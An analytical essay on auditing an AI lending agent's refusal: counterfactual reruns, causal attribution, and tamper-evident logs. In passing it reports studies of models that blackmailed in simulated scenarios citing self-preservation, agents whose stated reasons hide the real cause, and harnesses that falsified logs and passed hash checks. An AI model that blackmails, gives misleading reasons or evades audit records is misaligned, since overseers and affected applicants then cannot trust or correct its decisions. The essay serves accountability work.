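
*Follow the Norm* argues that a forum judges the account it receives, even one written afterwards, which would avoid the question of whether an agent's stated reasoning matches what moved it. The paper's experiments make it possible to say what such an account is evidence of.

The researchers trained some versions of three models on everyday social norms, such as being honest with a partner, and other versions on the reverse of those norms. They then gave each model dilemmas and asked it to choose an action and give its reason. In one dilemma, an AI assistant in a personnel department discovers that favouritism decided an appointment. Two people who did not know which version had produced each response sorted a sample of the reasons by type.

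Without special instructions, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40% of its reasons and moral principles in another 40%. After training on the inverted norms, 85% of its reasons appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. When a system prompt stressed honesty and fairness, even this version cited moral principles in every case. Under the opposite prompt, the original model appealed to self-interest in 85% of its reasons without any retraining. Each percentage rests on about 20 responses, and another model, Qwen, was more resistant to the training, but the results show clearly enough that the reasons a model gives reflect its training and its instructions.

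A collection of rationales can therefore reveal a lot about how someone has set up an agent. If the lender's agent began to cite "protecting the loan book from weak areas" the week after a change to its system prompt, a regulator would know to examine that change. Rationales may also help to predict what a model will do. Davies and Bearman cite a study of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues. The study makes "a positive case for faithfulness", in the words of its title, because the models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour.

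Neither use settles why the agent refused A-1047. *Follow the Norm* compared groups of responses from models that had been changed in known ways, whereas the applicant has one sentence from one model, and she knows nothing about its training. If prompts can shift stated reasons so easily, an instruction to justify every refusal by the lending policy could remove the postcode from the agent's explanations while the postcode still affected its decisions.

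A polished account can still mislead. The models trained on inverted norms gave some of the most explicit and internally consistent accounts in the study. *Follow the Norm* warns that such accounts are harder to contest than vague or contradictory ones, because readers who notice incoherence know that something is wrong.

Forums also check accounts against other evidence, contrary to the claim that they judge only the account. In the census case, the Supreme Court rejected a coherent account after comparing it with internal emails. Bovens's forum can question the actor, which would have little point if it had to accept whatever account it received.

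A rationale's weight as evidence depends on its content. A trace in which the agent counts the postcode against the applicant is a serious problem for the lender, much as the hostile notes were for the Canadian government in *Baker*. The remark may have had no effect on the outcome, as Du and colleagues' work suggests, but the lender would have to show that. A trace that never mentions the postcode helps the lender much less than a mention would hurt it, because models often follow a cue from a tool without recording it.

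## Can a recorded reason be tested by rerunning the decision?

The lender can change one fact in application A-1047, run it through its agent again and see whether the outcome changes. This *counterfactual test* is possible because the agent starts each application with no memory of the last, whereas a loan officer would remember having seen the application before. The test doesn't rely on anything the agent writes about itself.

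### Running the application again

Suppose an ombudsman has the lender run the application 100 times as it was, and 100 times with each of two changes. The first change lowers the debt payments in the credit file from 1,290 to 1,050 a month, which makes the ratio 35%. The second neutralises the postcode note, so that it describes local arrears as average. These results are invented:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 100 runs (invented) |
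|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95 |
| Ratio lowered to 35% | 90 |
| Postcode note neutralised | 10 |

At 35% the applicant is under the cap, so her ratio is no reason to refuse her, but the agent refuses almost as often as before. The drop from 95 to 90 could easily be chance. When the note is neutral and her ratio is still over the cap, the agent approves her nine times out of ten. The agent's stated reason is therefore wrong, although both figures in it are correct. The results would also disprove a record stating that the agent would have decided the same way without the note.

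The test measures how the agent tends to behave, but the applicant received the result of a single run. That run might have ended in refusal even with a neutral note. This is unlikely if the percentages are accurate. Only 10 runs in 100 end in refusal with a neutral note, so at least 85 of the 95 refusals, or 89%, depended on the unfavourable note.

The same approach has cast doubt on reasons that real models gave. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined simulated scenarios in which models resorted to blackmail and mentioned self-preservation in their reasoning traces. The researchers had the models regenerate the rest of each trace from different points and found that the sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision to blackmail.

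Neutralising the note is better than deleting it, because an empty search result may be unusual enough to affect the agent itself. Changing the note still leaves the postcode on the application form, so testing the postcode would take another batch of runs with a different address.

The agent must also reason afresh in the rerun. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small models a history in which a file was either locked or unlocked, followed by prewritten reasoning. When the researchers changed the history but kept the reasoning, the models changed what they did with the file in at most two of more than 100 pairs. If the lender edited the note but kept the original reasoning, it would probably get the same refusal and wrongly conclude that the note hadn't affected the decision.

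It is risky for an ombudsman to judge which documents mattered by reading them instead of rerunning the decision. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had an agent answer 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. Over 23,322 such observations, how useful a document looked on its own was almost unrelated to the effect of deleting it, with a rank correlation of −0.026.

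For one question, the agent had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage looked useless because it named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party, yet the agent needed her name for its next search. The study used one small model and counted a change in the next search or the number of turns as an effect, so a document could "matter" without changing the answer. Even so, a sentence about local arrears that looks unimportant could affect a decision more than a reader would expect.

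### When either factor is enough

Changing one factor at a time can make a factor seem irrelevant even though it was enough on its own to cause the decision. For example, a second agent might refuse if either the ratio is too high or the note is unfavourable. The figures are again invented, and the last row changes both factors at once.

| Version of the application | First agent: refusals in 100 | Second agent: refusals in 100 |
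|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95 | 95 |
| Ratio lowered to 35% | 90 | 94 |
| Note neutralised | 10 | 94 |
| Both changed | 5 | 5 |

If the lender stopped after the first three rows, it would conclude that neither factor affected the second agent. Changing either factor alone doesn't prevent a refusal because the other is still there. Only the last row shows that the two factors together account for almost all the refusals.

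The opposite mistake happens when a bad outcome needs two causes. Correcting either one prevents the outcome, so each looks fully responsible and their effects add up to about twice the true total. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles this with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. In a simulated failure that needed two bad steps, the method assigned the steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the equal split Shah had built in.

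The same method works for the second loan agent. Adding the high ratio to an otherwise clean application raises refusals from 5 to 94, a difference of 89. Adding it when the unfavourable note is already there raises them from 94 to 95, a difference of 1. The average for the ratio is 45, and the average for the note is also 45. For the first agent, the averages are 5 for the ratio and 85 for the note.

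These numbers do not measure shares of blame. The second agent's stated reason is true but incomplete. The agent broke the law if the law forbids any reliance on postcodes. But if the applicant has to show that she would have received the loan without the note, she loses, because the agent would have refused her on the ratio alone. The lender needs to know which legal question it is answering before choosing the test.

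Testing combinations of factors soon requires too many runs to be practical. If each factor has two possible values, two factors give four combinations, but ten give 1,024. At 100 runs per combination, that is more than 100,000 runs for one refused loan. In practice, somebody has to choose a few factors to test, and a list of everything the agent read is a good place to start.

### Which step made the difference?

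The note could have influenced the refusal directly, or it could have changed what the agent did before deciding, for example by making the agent less likely to look for evidence of a secure job.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a test for the direct influence that takes little computation. The test keeps the history up to one decision, edits only what the model can see at that point, and compares repeated samples of the model's next action. Rerunning the whole task takes more computation, and the results are harder to interpret because later steps can change for unrelated reasons. But in A-1047, the note may have kept the agent from looking for some evidence, and a test that started at the final decision would miss that effect.

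Mahale separates these influences mathematically. An auditor picks a step and *redraws* it, letting the agent choose again from the same information. The effect is the average outcome after redrawing minus the outcome of the original run. Its size depends on how the auditor treats the later steps:

- For the *marginal effect*, later steps choose again with fresh randomness.
- For the *effect with the original randomness held fixed*, later steps choose again but reuse their original random draws. Statisticians call this method common random numbers.
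- For the *direct effect*, later steps repeat their original actions, whatever the redrawn step did.

A language model normally assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or word fragment), then uses a random number to select one. Reusing the same random numbers when rerunning a decision removes one source of accidental differences between the two runs.

Mahale compares the three effects on an artificial chain of four steps, numbered from 0. Steps 0 and 2 are coin tosses that affect nothing. Step 1 is a retrieval that comes out as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 3 is a tool call that copies step 1 with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is

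Y = w × (step 1) + (1 − w) × (step 3), with w = 0.5.

In a loan decision, a 1 at step 1 could mean that the agent found an unfavourable note, a 1 at step 3 could mean that it recommended refusal, and Y could be the applicant's final risk score. In the original run, step 1 was 1 and step 3 copied it, so Y was 1.

| Step | Role | Marginal effect | Effect with original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
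| 0 | Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Redrawing step 1 gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and step 3 usually follows step 1's value, so Y averages 0.5, which is 0.5 below the original outcome. If step 3 is held at 1, Y averages 0.75, so the direct effect of redrawing step 1 is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 comes through step 3.

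Step 0 affects nothing, yet it has the same marginal effect as step 1. When the auditor redraws step 0 and every step after it, step 1 is redrawn too, so Y averages 0.5 and a change caused by step 1 is attributed to step 0. Mahale proves that the two marginal effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more data would not separate them. Holding the original randomness fixed does separate them, because steps 1 and 3 then come out as before and the effect of step 0 is exactly zero.

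A step can influence the outcome even when its measured effect is exactly zero. In one run in ten, step 3 does the opposite of step 1. If the auditor reuses the random draw from such a run, step 3 will do the opposite whatever step 1 chooses. One of them is always 1 and the other 0, so Y is always 0.5 and redrawing step 1 appears to have no effect. But if step 3 is held to its original action, the direct effect of step 1 is 0.25 in size. When step 3 is free to respond, its response cancels that direct effect. This happens only if the two steps have equal weight, and it never occurred at the five other weights that Mahale tried.

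A measured effect of zero can also come from a step that never varies, which is probably a more common problem for lenders. If the agent searches the internal notes for every applicant, redrawing that step produces the same search each time, so the measured effect is zero even if the note decides every case. Mahale therefore wants auditors to report how often redrawing a step changed its action. For A-1047, the ombudsman should change the search result rather than redraw the decision to search. Shah's software allows this, and can also force a different action, edit the history or switch to another model.

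Shah gets around the problem with marginal effects differently, using the *point-of-commitment rule*. The rule picks the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero, which is the last point at which choosing again could have rescued the run. Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the chain, and it picked the tool call every time. With the original randomness held fixed, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the 60 runs, so the two methods disagreed in those 52.

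Neither is mistaken, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's measure finds the step whose own action made the difference. In the loan case, the first might lead an investigator to the model's final decision, and the second to whoever let the agent search notes about postcodes. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses another definition, under which a step is responsible if at least one proposed correction to it turns a failure into a success. A report that identifies "the step that caused the refusal" is therefore incomplete without the definition it used.

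Mahale's results come from chains with a known structure, not from a working agent. Mahale planned an experiment on a live, regulated system to test whether the steps that stand out in ordinary monitoring records are the ones that caused the decision. No such system was available, so Mahale published the plan without running the experiment.

Results from real coding agents are discouraging. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search a software project for the files related to a reported problem. Replaying 1,901 continuations from 190 points in 38 tasks took 12.7 hours, yet the effects of individual steps were too weak to locate with a feasible number of replays. AI judges that read the whole trace did identify steps as responsible, but they chose different steps when they could see the later ones. The ombudsman's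 question about A-1047 is easier because it concerns one suspicious document and a yes-or-no outcome.

### What a rerun needs

The log of A-1047 is not enough to rerun the decision. Mahale gives twelve requirements for records that would support this kind of analysis, and the table lists the ones that matter most for the loan.

| What to store | Why | What the A-1047 log has |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, and the software and hardware that ran it | Another version or set-up may decide differently | The agent's version |
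| Full context: everything the model saw at each step | Wording and order can affect the decision | Short descriptions |
| Tool results, with the time of each reading | A credit file may have changed since | Selected figures |
| Random draws | To give later steps their original randomness | Nothing |
| Whether each tool can safely run again | To avoid repeating real actions | Nothing |

The random draws take little storage if the designers plan for them. The system can generate each draw from a key made up of the run's identifier, the step number and the repetition number, then reproduce it later from the same key. Mahale points out that nobody can add these keys afterwards. The probability the model gave to each possible token takes the most storage of any item on the full list. Without it, estimates of indirect effects are still possible but less precise. Mahale reached these conclusions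 about storage by reasoning, as no company has yet tried to meet the requirements.

"Full context" means the input the model received, which may differ from the complete history. Some agent software shortens a long conversation by dropping or summarising earlier parts. He and colleagues warn that this can make a valid replay impossible, because the history no longer determines the model's input. The lender would have to save the shortened version as well.

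Even with a complete record, the lender can't rerun a decision if the model that made it no longer exists. When a vendor retires a model, the lender can run A-1047 on its replacement, but that tests a different model. The applicant may complain months after the refusal, and a court case may take years. The lender could use a model whose weights it can keep, or get a contractual promise that the old version will remain available. It could also test a sample of refusals in the week it makes them, while everything needed for the tests is still available. That wouldn't help an applicant outside the sample, but it would show whether the agent generally relied on the notes.

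Another obstacle is that a model may give different answers to the same prompt, even when its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, is set to zero so that it always picks the highest-scoring one. Mahale reports an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

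Rerunning a decision can produce different text, partly because of other customers' requests. A serving system processes requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this can change which token is chosen when the top two scores are almost equal. One different token can then change the rest of the text.

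Batch size affects a model's output erratically. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the output for one prompt changed at token 58 in a batch of 8, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

Operators can prevent this with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. In the Thinking Machines experiment, such software reduced the 80 answers to one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely available serving program. But a lender that rents a model from a vendor can't install this software, and it doesn't guarantee the same result on a different chip.

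Exact repetition matters most for the measure that holds the original randomness fixed. The ombudsman's test compares refusal rates over many runs, so it can tolerate some variation. Mahale recommends first rerunning the decision unchanged to measure that variation, then ignoring any effect that is no larger. A fall from 95 refusals to 10 would easily exceed the variation, but a fall from 95 to 90 might not.

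Tools complicate reruns because they act on the world. A rerun must not send the applicant 300 more letters, and a fresh credit search could appear on her credit file. Mahale wants each tool labeled as safe or unsafe to repeat, and wants the replay system to refuse to run the unsafe ones and record the refusal. Shah avoided the problem by using simulated tools.

For A-1047, the lender can supply the stored documents and stop the run just before the agent sends its decision. But the rerun may take a new path. With a neutral note, the agent might ask the applicant's employer about her job, which it didn't do the first time, so there would be no stored reply. Inventing one would add another change to the test. In the study by He and colleagues, new actions could get real results because a software project, unlike an employer, can be restored to its earlier state.

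### Letting a solver make the decision

If a recorded reason fails the test, the lender can make the record true in two ways. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat a model's description of itself, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one", as a claim to compare with its behaviour on related inputs. Developers can then train the model either to describe its behaviour accurately or to behave as it described. With the first kind of training, the lender's agent would report that it relied on the note; with the second, it would follow the ratio, as the lender's policy requires. The lender would still need reruns to check whether the training had worked.

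VERDICT, the system in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), uses a *solver* instead of a language model to decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. First, a language model translates the trial's entry criteria into formal conditions and looks up each one in the patient's record. It marks each value as observed, supplied by a policy on missing information, or unresolved. The solver then makes the decision, and a second solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse it. Finally, a language model puts the result into plain English, but it can't change the decision.

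Suppose the lending policy says to approve an applicant whose ratio is at most 40% or who has a secure job. The language model would extract a ratio of 43% and find no evidence about the job, which would then count as not secure under the policy on missing information. The solver would refuse the loan because neither condition holds, and would report that meeting either one would reverse the decision. The recorded derivation would be the cause of the refusal, because the solver would have reached the refusal by carrying it out. The postcode doesn't appear in the rule, so it can't affect this stage.

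The extra step did not make the decisions less accurate. VERDICT had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, with every model tested on two sets of patients and trials. On the set with official judgements, it scored 0.828 with GPT-5-mini, while the best language-only system scored 0.776. Only one clinician compared its explanations with those of two language-only systems, using a small sample of 16 cases for each. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations in 13 cases against one system, with three ties, and in 11 against the other, with two ties.

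Consistency is a clearer advantage of a solver, which applies a policy the same way each time if it receives the right values. Two language-only systems received an explicit policy on missing information, with its implications for each condition already worked out, but reached the decision it required in only 71–81% of cases.

The researchers also ran a counterfactual test on stated reasons. When a system rejected a patient, they had a model edit the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the system again. Language-only systems changed their decision in 26.6–65.0% of these cases. When the decision stayed the same, either the stated reasons had not affected it or some unstated reason was also enough for a rejection. Either way, a patient who resolved every listed problem would still be rejected.

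VERDICT always changed its decision when the researchers changed the formal values directly, since the solver had calculated which changes would reverse it. In the fairer comparison, which starts from edited text that a language model has to translate again, VERDICT changed its decision 84.3% of the time. This figure is uncertain because a clinician judged only 7 of 15 sampled VERDICT edits to be valid. The corrected estimate is 80.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 95%.

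Errors can still enter before the solver starts. The researchers traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT, using GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the official judgements:

| Source of disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing information, treated differently from the official judgements | 31 |
| Official judgements that were broader than strict eligibility | 14 |
| Errors in translating the criteria or the record | 10 |
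| Criteria that nobody could check from the patient's record | 3 |
| Criteria missing from the input | 1 |

Translation errors changed 10 of 363 decisions, or 2.8%. In some trials, the system turned a numerical range into a single limit, such as "at least 18" for "aged 18 to 65". The patient records were synthetic and tidier than real ones, so a hospital would probably see more errors.

Missing information is the bigger problem. In one case, VERDICT found a 65-year-old man eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lung because he met the minimum age, and listed 12 other items to confirm at his visit. The decision matched the reference answer, but it rested mostly on a policy of assuming that unrecorded requirements would be met. A lender with the opposite policy would refuse people for gaps in their paperwork. VERDICT at least shows these assumptions, so an applicant can supply what is missing.

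The solver also can't detect a false input. If the language model counts the repaid debt, the refusal will be wrong even though the record accurately states the reason for it. But the record will also show where the figure came from.

This approach suits decisions whose rules break down into conditions that someone can check against a file, such as income limits, deadlines and required documents. Many benefit claims, refunds and routine loans are like this. It works less well when the rule depends on whether a hardship is "exceptional" or a post is "hateful". A designer can turn such a word into a yes-or-no condition, but a language model then has to choose the answer, and its reason for that answer may be as unreliable as the agent's reason for refusing A-1047.

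"Secure job" falls somewhere in between. The lender could define it as a permanent contract that has lasted at least a year, which a solver can check. To allow for unusual careers, it needs a judgement from the model or one of its staff. If the model reads the postcode note while making that judgement, the note could influence it, and the solver would treat the result as a fact about her job. The lender can test for this by rerunning only that judgement with and without the note, and can prevent it by giving the model only the employment documents.

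## Can the record be protected from tampering and omission?

A rerun tests the agent on the documents the lender has stored. If someone at the lender deletes the postcode note from the file, the ombudsman won't know there was a note to test. If someone rewrites the agent's reason after the applicant complains, the ombudsman will test the wrong reason. Cryptography can expose both changes if the lender sets it up before the decision.

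### Hash chains, signatures and commitments

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short string called a *digest*. The same text always gives the same digest, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives it too. In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the loan log, with invented digests of four characters (real ones are much longer):

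| Entry | Content | Digest of the previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:23, searched internal notes, found one | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | 10:02:31, calculated ratio, 43% | 4f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | 10:02:38, sent decision, refused | 9c07 | e2b8 |

Suppose someone changes "found one" to "found none". The digest of entry 1 becomes, say, 71d3, but entry 2 still contains 4f1a, so the mismatch reveals the edit. To hide it, they would have to put 71d3 into entry 2. That would change the digest of entry 2, so they would also have to correct entry 3, and the chain would no longer end in e2b8.

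Anyone who controls the whole file can make all these corrections in a moment. The chain therefore protects the log against the lender only if somebody else holds a copy of the latest digest. If the lender sent e2b8 to the ombudsman on the day of the refusal, a rewritten log will not match it.

A *digital signature* on an entry is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check shows which key signed the entry, but not who used it. If the agent's key is stored on the lender's server, an administrator there can sign a new version of the entry.

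To show when a record was made, the lender can use an outside *time-stamping authority*, which receives a digest of the record, adds the time and signs both without seeing the text. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), this shows that the record existed in a particular form "at or before" that time. *Mandato* (2026) notes that in the EU, timestamps from officially qualified providers also carry a legal presumption of integrity.

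The lender can combine these tools to fix the agent's reason before the refusal goes out, without yet showing it to anyone. This is called a *commitment*:

1. At 10:02:36, the lender's system adds a long random number to the agent's reason and calculates the digest of the two together.
2. It sends the digest to the time-stamping authority.
3. At 10:02:38, it sends the refusal.
4. If the applicant complains, the lender reveals the reason and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the digest.

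The random number stops outsiders from guessing the reason. Without it, they could calculate the digest of "debt payments are 41% of income", then 42%, then 43%, until one matched. The lender must also make only one commitment per application. Otherwise it could commit to two reasons, one about the ratio and one about job changes, and later reveal whichever suited it.

TRACE also requires a record before an action, but a commitment lets an outsider check that the record came first. The commitment would be good evidence that the lender had met the legal rule against late reasons.

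| Technique | What it shows | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Integrity: the entries have not changed since an outsider received the latest digest | Rewrite the chain before sending the digest |
| Signature | Author: the holder of a particular key signed this text | Use or steal the key |
| Outside timestamp | Timing: the text existed by a certain time | Get the authority to backdate it |
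| Commitment | The reason revealed later is the one fixed earlier | Commit to several reasons and reveal one |

None of these techniques shows that an entry was true when the agent or lender made it, or that the log is complete. If the agent generated a false reason at 10:02:35, the commitment preserves it unchanged.

Signatures may also lose value as evidence over time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. If a signature scheme fails, someone could forge an old record in the lender's name, and the lender could disown a genuine one. The findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. A lender that expects disputes to last for years could therefore sign its old records again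 under those standards while the original signatures are still sound.

### Two designs for agents

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for AI agents that uses hash chains, with optional signatures and outside timestamps. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards and accepts drafts from anyone. The IETF's page lists the March 2026 version as an individual document with no intended status, so it is not an adopted standard. The August version expires in February 2027 unless Sharif updates it.

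Every record in the August version has twelve mandatory fields:

- identifiers for the record, the agent, the agent's software version and the session;
- the time, and whether the software made the record before, during or after the action;
- the type of action, its details and its outcome;
- how thoroughly other systems have verified the agent's identity;
- the identifier and digest of the previous record.

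None of these is a field for the reason behind a decision, although Sharif describes the format as recording "what agents did and why". The details of an agent's decision must include the decision's type, such as "reject", and may include the policy that governed it, the number of alternatives considered and a digest of the reasoning trace. The draft's denial codes give the reason a system blocked an agent, such as a revoked identity, not the reason an agent refused a borrower. An agent must, however, give a reason when it passes a case to a person.

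The draft also bans raw inputs and outputs from the log to protect privacy. For A-1047, the log would show that the agent used the search tool and include a digest of what came back, but not the postcode note itself. If the lender keeps the note in a separate system, the digest can confirm that it is the one the agent received, but it can't be used to recover a deleted note.

One useful rule requires high-risk systems to make a record before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message. The log would therefore show that the agent's refusal was authorised before the letter went out. Sharif estimates that creating a signed record takes about 2 milliseconds and getting an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. Timestamping all seven log entries would add at most about a second and a half to the 27 seconds the agent spent on A-1047.

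Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people who run agents on their own computers, where no company keeps a log, are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what the agents did. Zhang built a program called PunkGo to provide this record. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks their permissions. Only PunkGo can write to the log.

PunkGo uses a *Merkle tree* instead of a chain. PunkGo combines the digests of the entries in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single digest, the *root*, covers the whole log. To prove that an entry is in a log of four entries, PunkGo supplies the digest of the entry beside it and the combined digest of the other two. A checker combines these with the entry's own digest and compares the result with the root.

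In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof that an entry is included takes only 14 digests, or 448 bytes. If a lender used this method, a borrower could check that her refusal was in the log without seeing anyone else's. With a simple chain, she would have to work through every later entry.

On a desktop computer, PunkGo typically took about 1.3 milliseconds to record an action that changed something, and it could handle about 400 actions a second. Producing a proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries. Testing with 100,000 entries was impractical because the program reloads every digest each time, a problem Zhang expects to fix.

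An agent runs a command itself and submits the result to PunkGo, which checks the format but not whether the result is true. PunkGo also rejects forbidden actions without logging them. In a test with 20 actions, it logged only the 15 that were allowed. If the lender had barred its agent from the internal notes and the agent kept trying to open them, the log would not show those attempts.

Finally, anyone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo and rebuild the tree. On a home computer that person is the owner, who has little reason to falsify their own log, but at the lender it would be an employee of the company under investigation.

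### Why a signed log may be incomplete

Auditors distinguish between checking that the recorded events happened and checking that the record includes every event. Zhao and colleagues prove that auditors cannot establish that a record is complete from a log written only by the party under audit.

Suppose the lender claims that its agent never searched the internal notes in March, and the auditor has only the agent's signed log, which lists no searches. Either the agent made no searches, or it made one that is missing from the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that relies on the log alone must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent did search, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

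Signatures and hash chains can't reveal a search that was never logged, because there is no entry to sign or hash. Even if the ombudsman held a copy of the latest digest, it would still match the log.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can pass verification even when the log was false from the start. An agent's *harness* is the program that carries out the model's tool calls, and it usually writes the log too. They added a hash chain to a real harness and made the harness falsify its log during 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never generated. The hash chain passed verification every time.

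Logs can also be incomplete without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model's reply contains several calls, SWE-agent rejects it and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with unmodified software, 19 logs were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason.

Even careful readers often miss tampering. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, one of the better AI examiners flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Dai and colleagues also checked 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it.

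### A second writer

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose a second record from a writer outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it. In their hypothetical example, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. Comparing the records reveals the discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

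For the lender, the second writer could be the database that holds the internal notes, if a separate team runs it and it keeps its own list of searches. Suppose the 10:02:23 entry is missing from the agent's log, but the database shows a search by the agent's account at that time. If nobody else can use the account, the database record disproves the claim that the agent never searched the notes. The auditor should also look for searches that appear only in the agent's log, because they may never have happened.

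Supporting the lender's claim is harder than disproving it. The auditor would have to know that the database recorded every search and that the agent had no other way to get the notes. If an employee had copied the notes into a spreadsheet that the agent could open, the database's list of searches would prove very little.

The second writer also has to be independent of anyone who might want to change the record. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft rather than a standard, the log's operator signs the entries so that an agent cannot forge its own history. This protects the lender from its agent, but not the applicant from a lender that operates the log itself. Having a separate team at the lender run the log helps somewhat, but that team may answer to the same managers.

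Records held by the company that supplies the model would be stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues kept a second record of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's log. Using rules they had fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The model provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the second record exactly. For A-1047, the provider's copy would show that the model received the postcode note, and how it was worded, whatever the lender's file now contains. The experiment used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rate may differ for lending.

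A harness can also give the model false information. In a further test, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result appeared in both the log and the model's messages. A separate record of the programs that had run on the computer exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to alter. If the lender's software altered the applicant's credit file in the same way, the model provider's copy would contain the altered version, and only the credit agency's copy would reveal the change.

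No second writer can record the operative reason, but one can help with a rerun by confirming which documents to use.

### How people react to record-keeping

The people who run these systems may also change their behaviour once they have to keep records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey that Brandes cites, which covered 100 practitioners in 21 countries. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. One reported that colleagues had become "more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

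But 23 of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. The survey offers less evidence of falsified records than Brandes's summary suggests, because Chappidi and colleagues say only that people *may* falsify them. The closest first-hand account is from a respondent who had seen people "performing mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

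A hash chain with an outside copy of the latest digest could expose that trick, because both sets of changes would leave traces. It would not expose an employee who originally entered the flattering figure. Making old records harder to change may encourage people to falsify new ones, though the survey did not test this.

The survey's respondents were volunteers from an online panel, most with no more than five years' experience, and its questions were not specifically about AI agents. Still, it shows a drawback that is mostly missing from the technical papers. 47% of respondents said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". If the lender's staff expect managers to use every explanation against them, they may write less when they overrule the agent.

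### The costs of keeping reasons

A reasoning trace for A-1047 would contain the applicant's income, debts and address. It might also contain guesses, for example that payments to a clinic mean she is ill. Data protection law may require the lender to delete this material eventually, but removing an entry breaks a hash chain.

*Mandato* puts only digests of sensitive values in the log, so the lender can reveal a value later without filling the log with personal data. Sharif replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original digest, so software can still check the rest of the chain. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and later destroying the key to make them unreadable, but has not built this yet.

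With all three methods, once the lender deletes the text or destroys the key, an ombudsman can see that a record existed but cannot read it. The lender should therefore keep the text for at least as long as the applicant can complain. A digest can also reveal the applicant's income, because anyone can test every plausible figure until one matches. Adding a random number to the text before computing the digest prevents this, as it does for commitments, if the lender deletes the number along with the text.

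Traces may also reveal trade secrets, such as the lending policy and the instructions in the prompt. Some of the people Chappidi and colleagues surveyed worried that leaked records would help competitors, or that cloud providers would use the records for their own purposes. These are reasons to show the traces only to a regulator or court, as with the trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but not to stop keeping them, since the lender already has to protect the policy and the applicant's bank statements.

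Storage is probably the smallest burden. Sharif estimates that 10,000 records a day, enough for about 1,400 applications at seven records each, would take up 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. Full prompts and traces need more space. The second record that Dai and colleagues stored was 2.78 times the size of the logs it was used to check, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step.

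The most serious drawback may be that companies record less because the records could be used against them in court. A trace that mentions the postcode could damage the lender's case, so its lawyers may advise it to keep only the agent's final sentence, or to tell the agent to reason as briefly as possible. None of these papers measures how often this happens, but in the survey, 16% of respondents said their organisation had to record information it would prefer not to.

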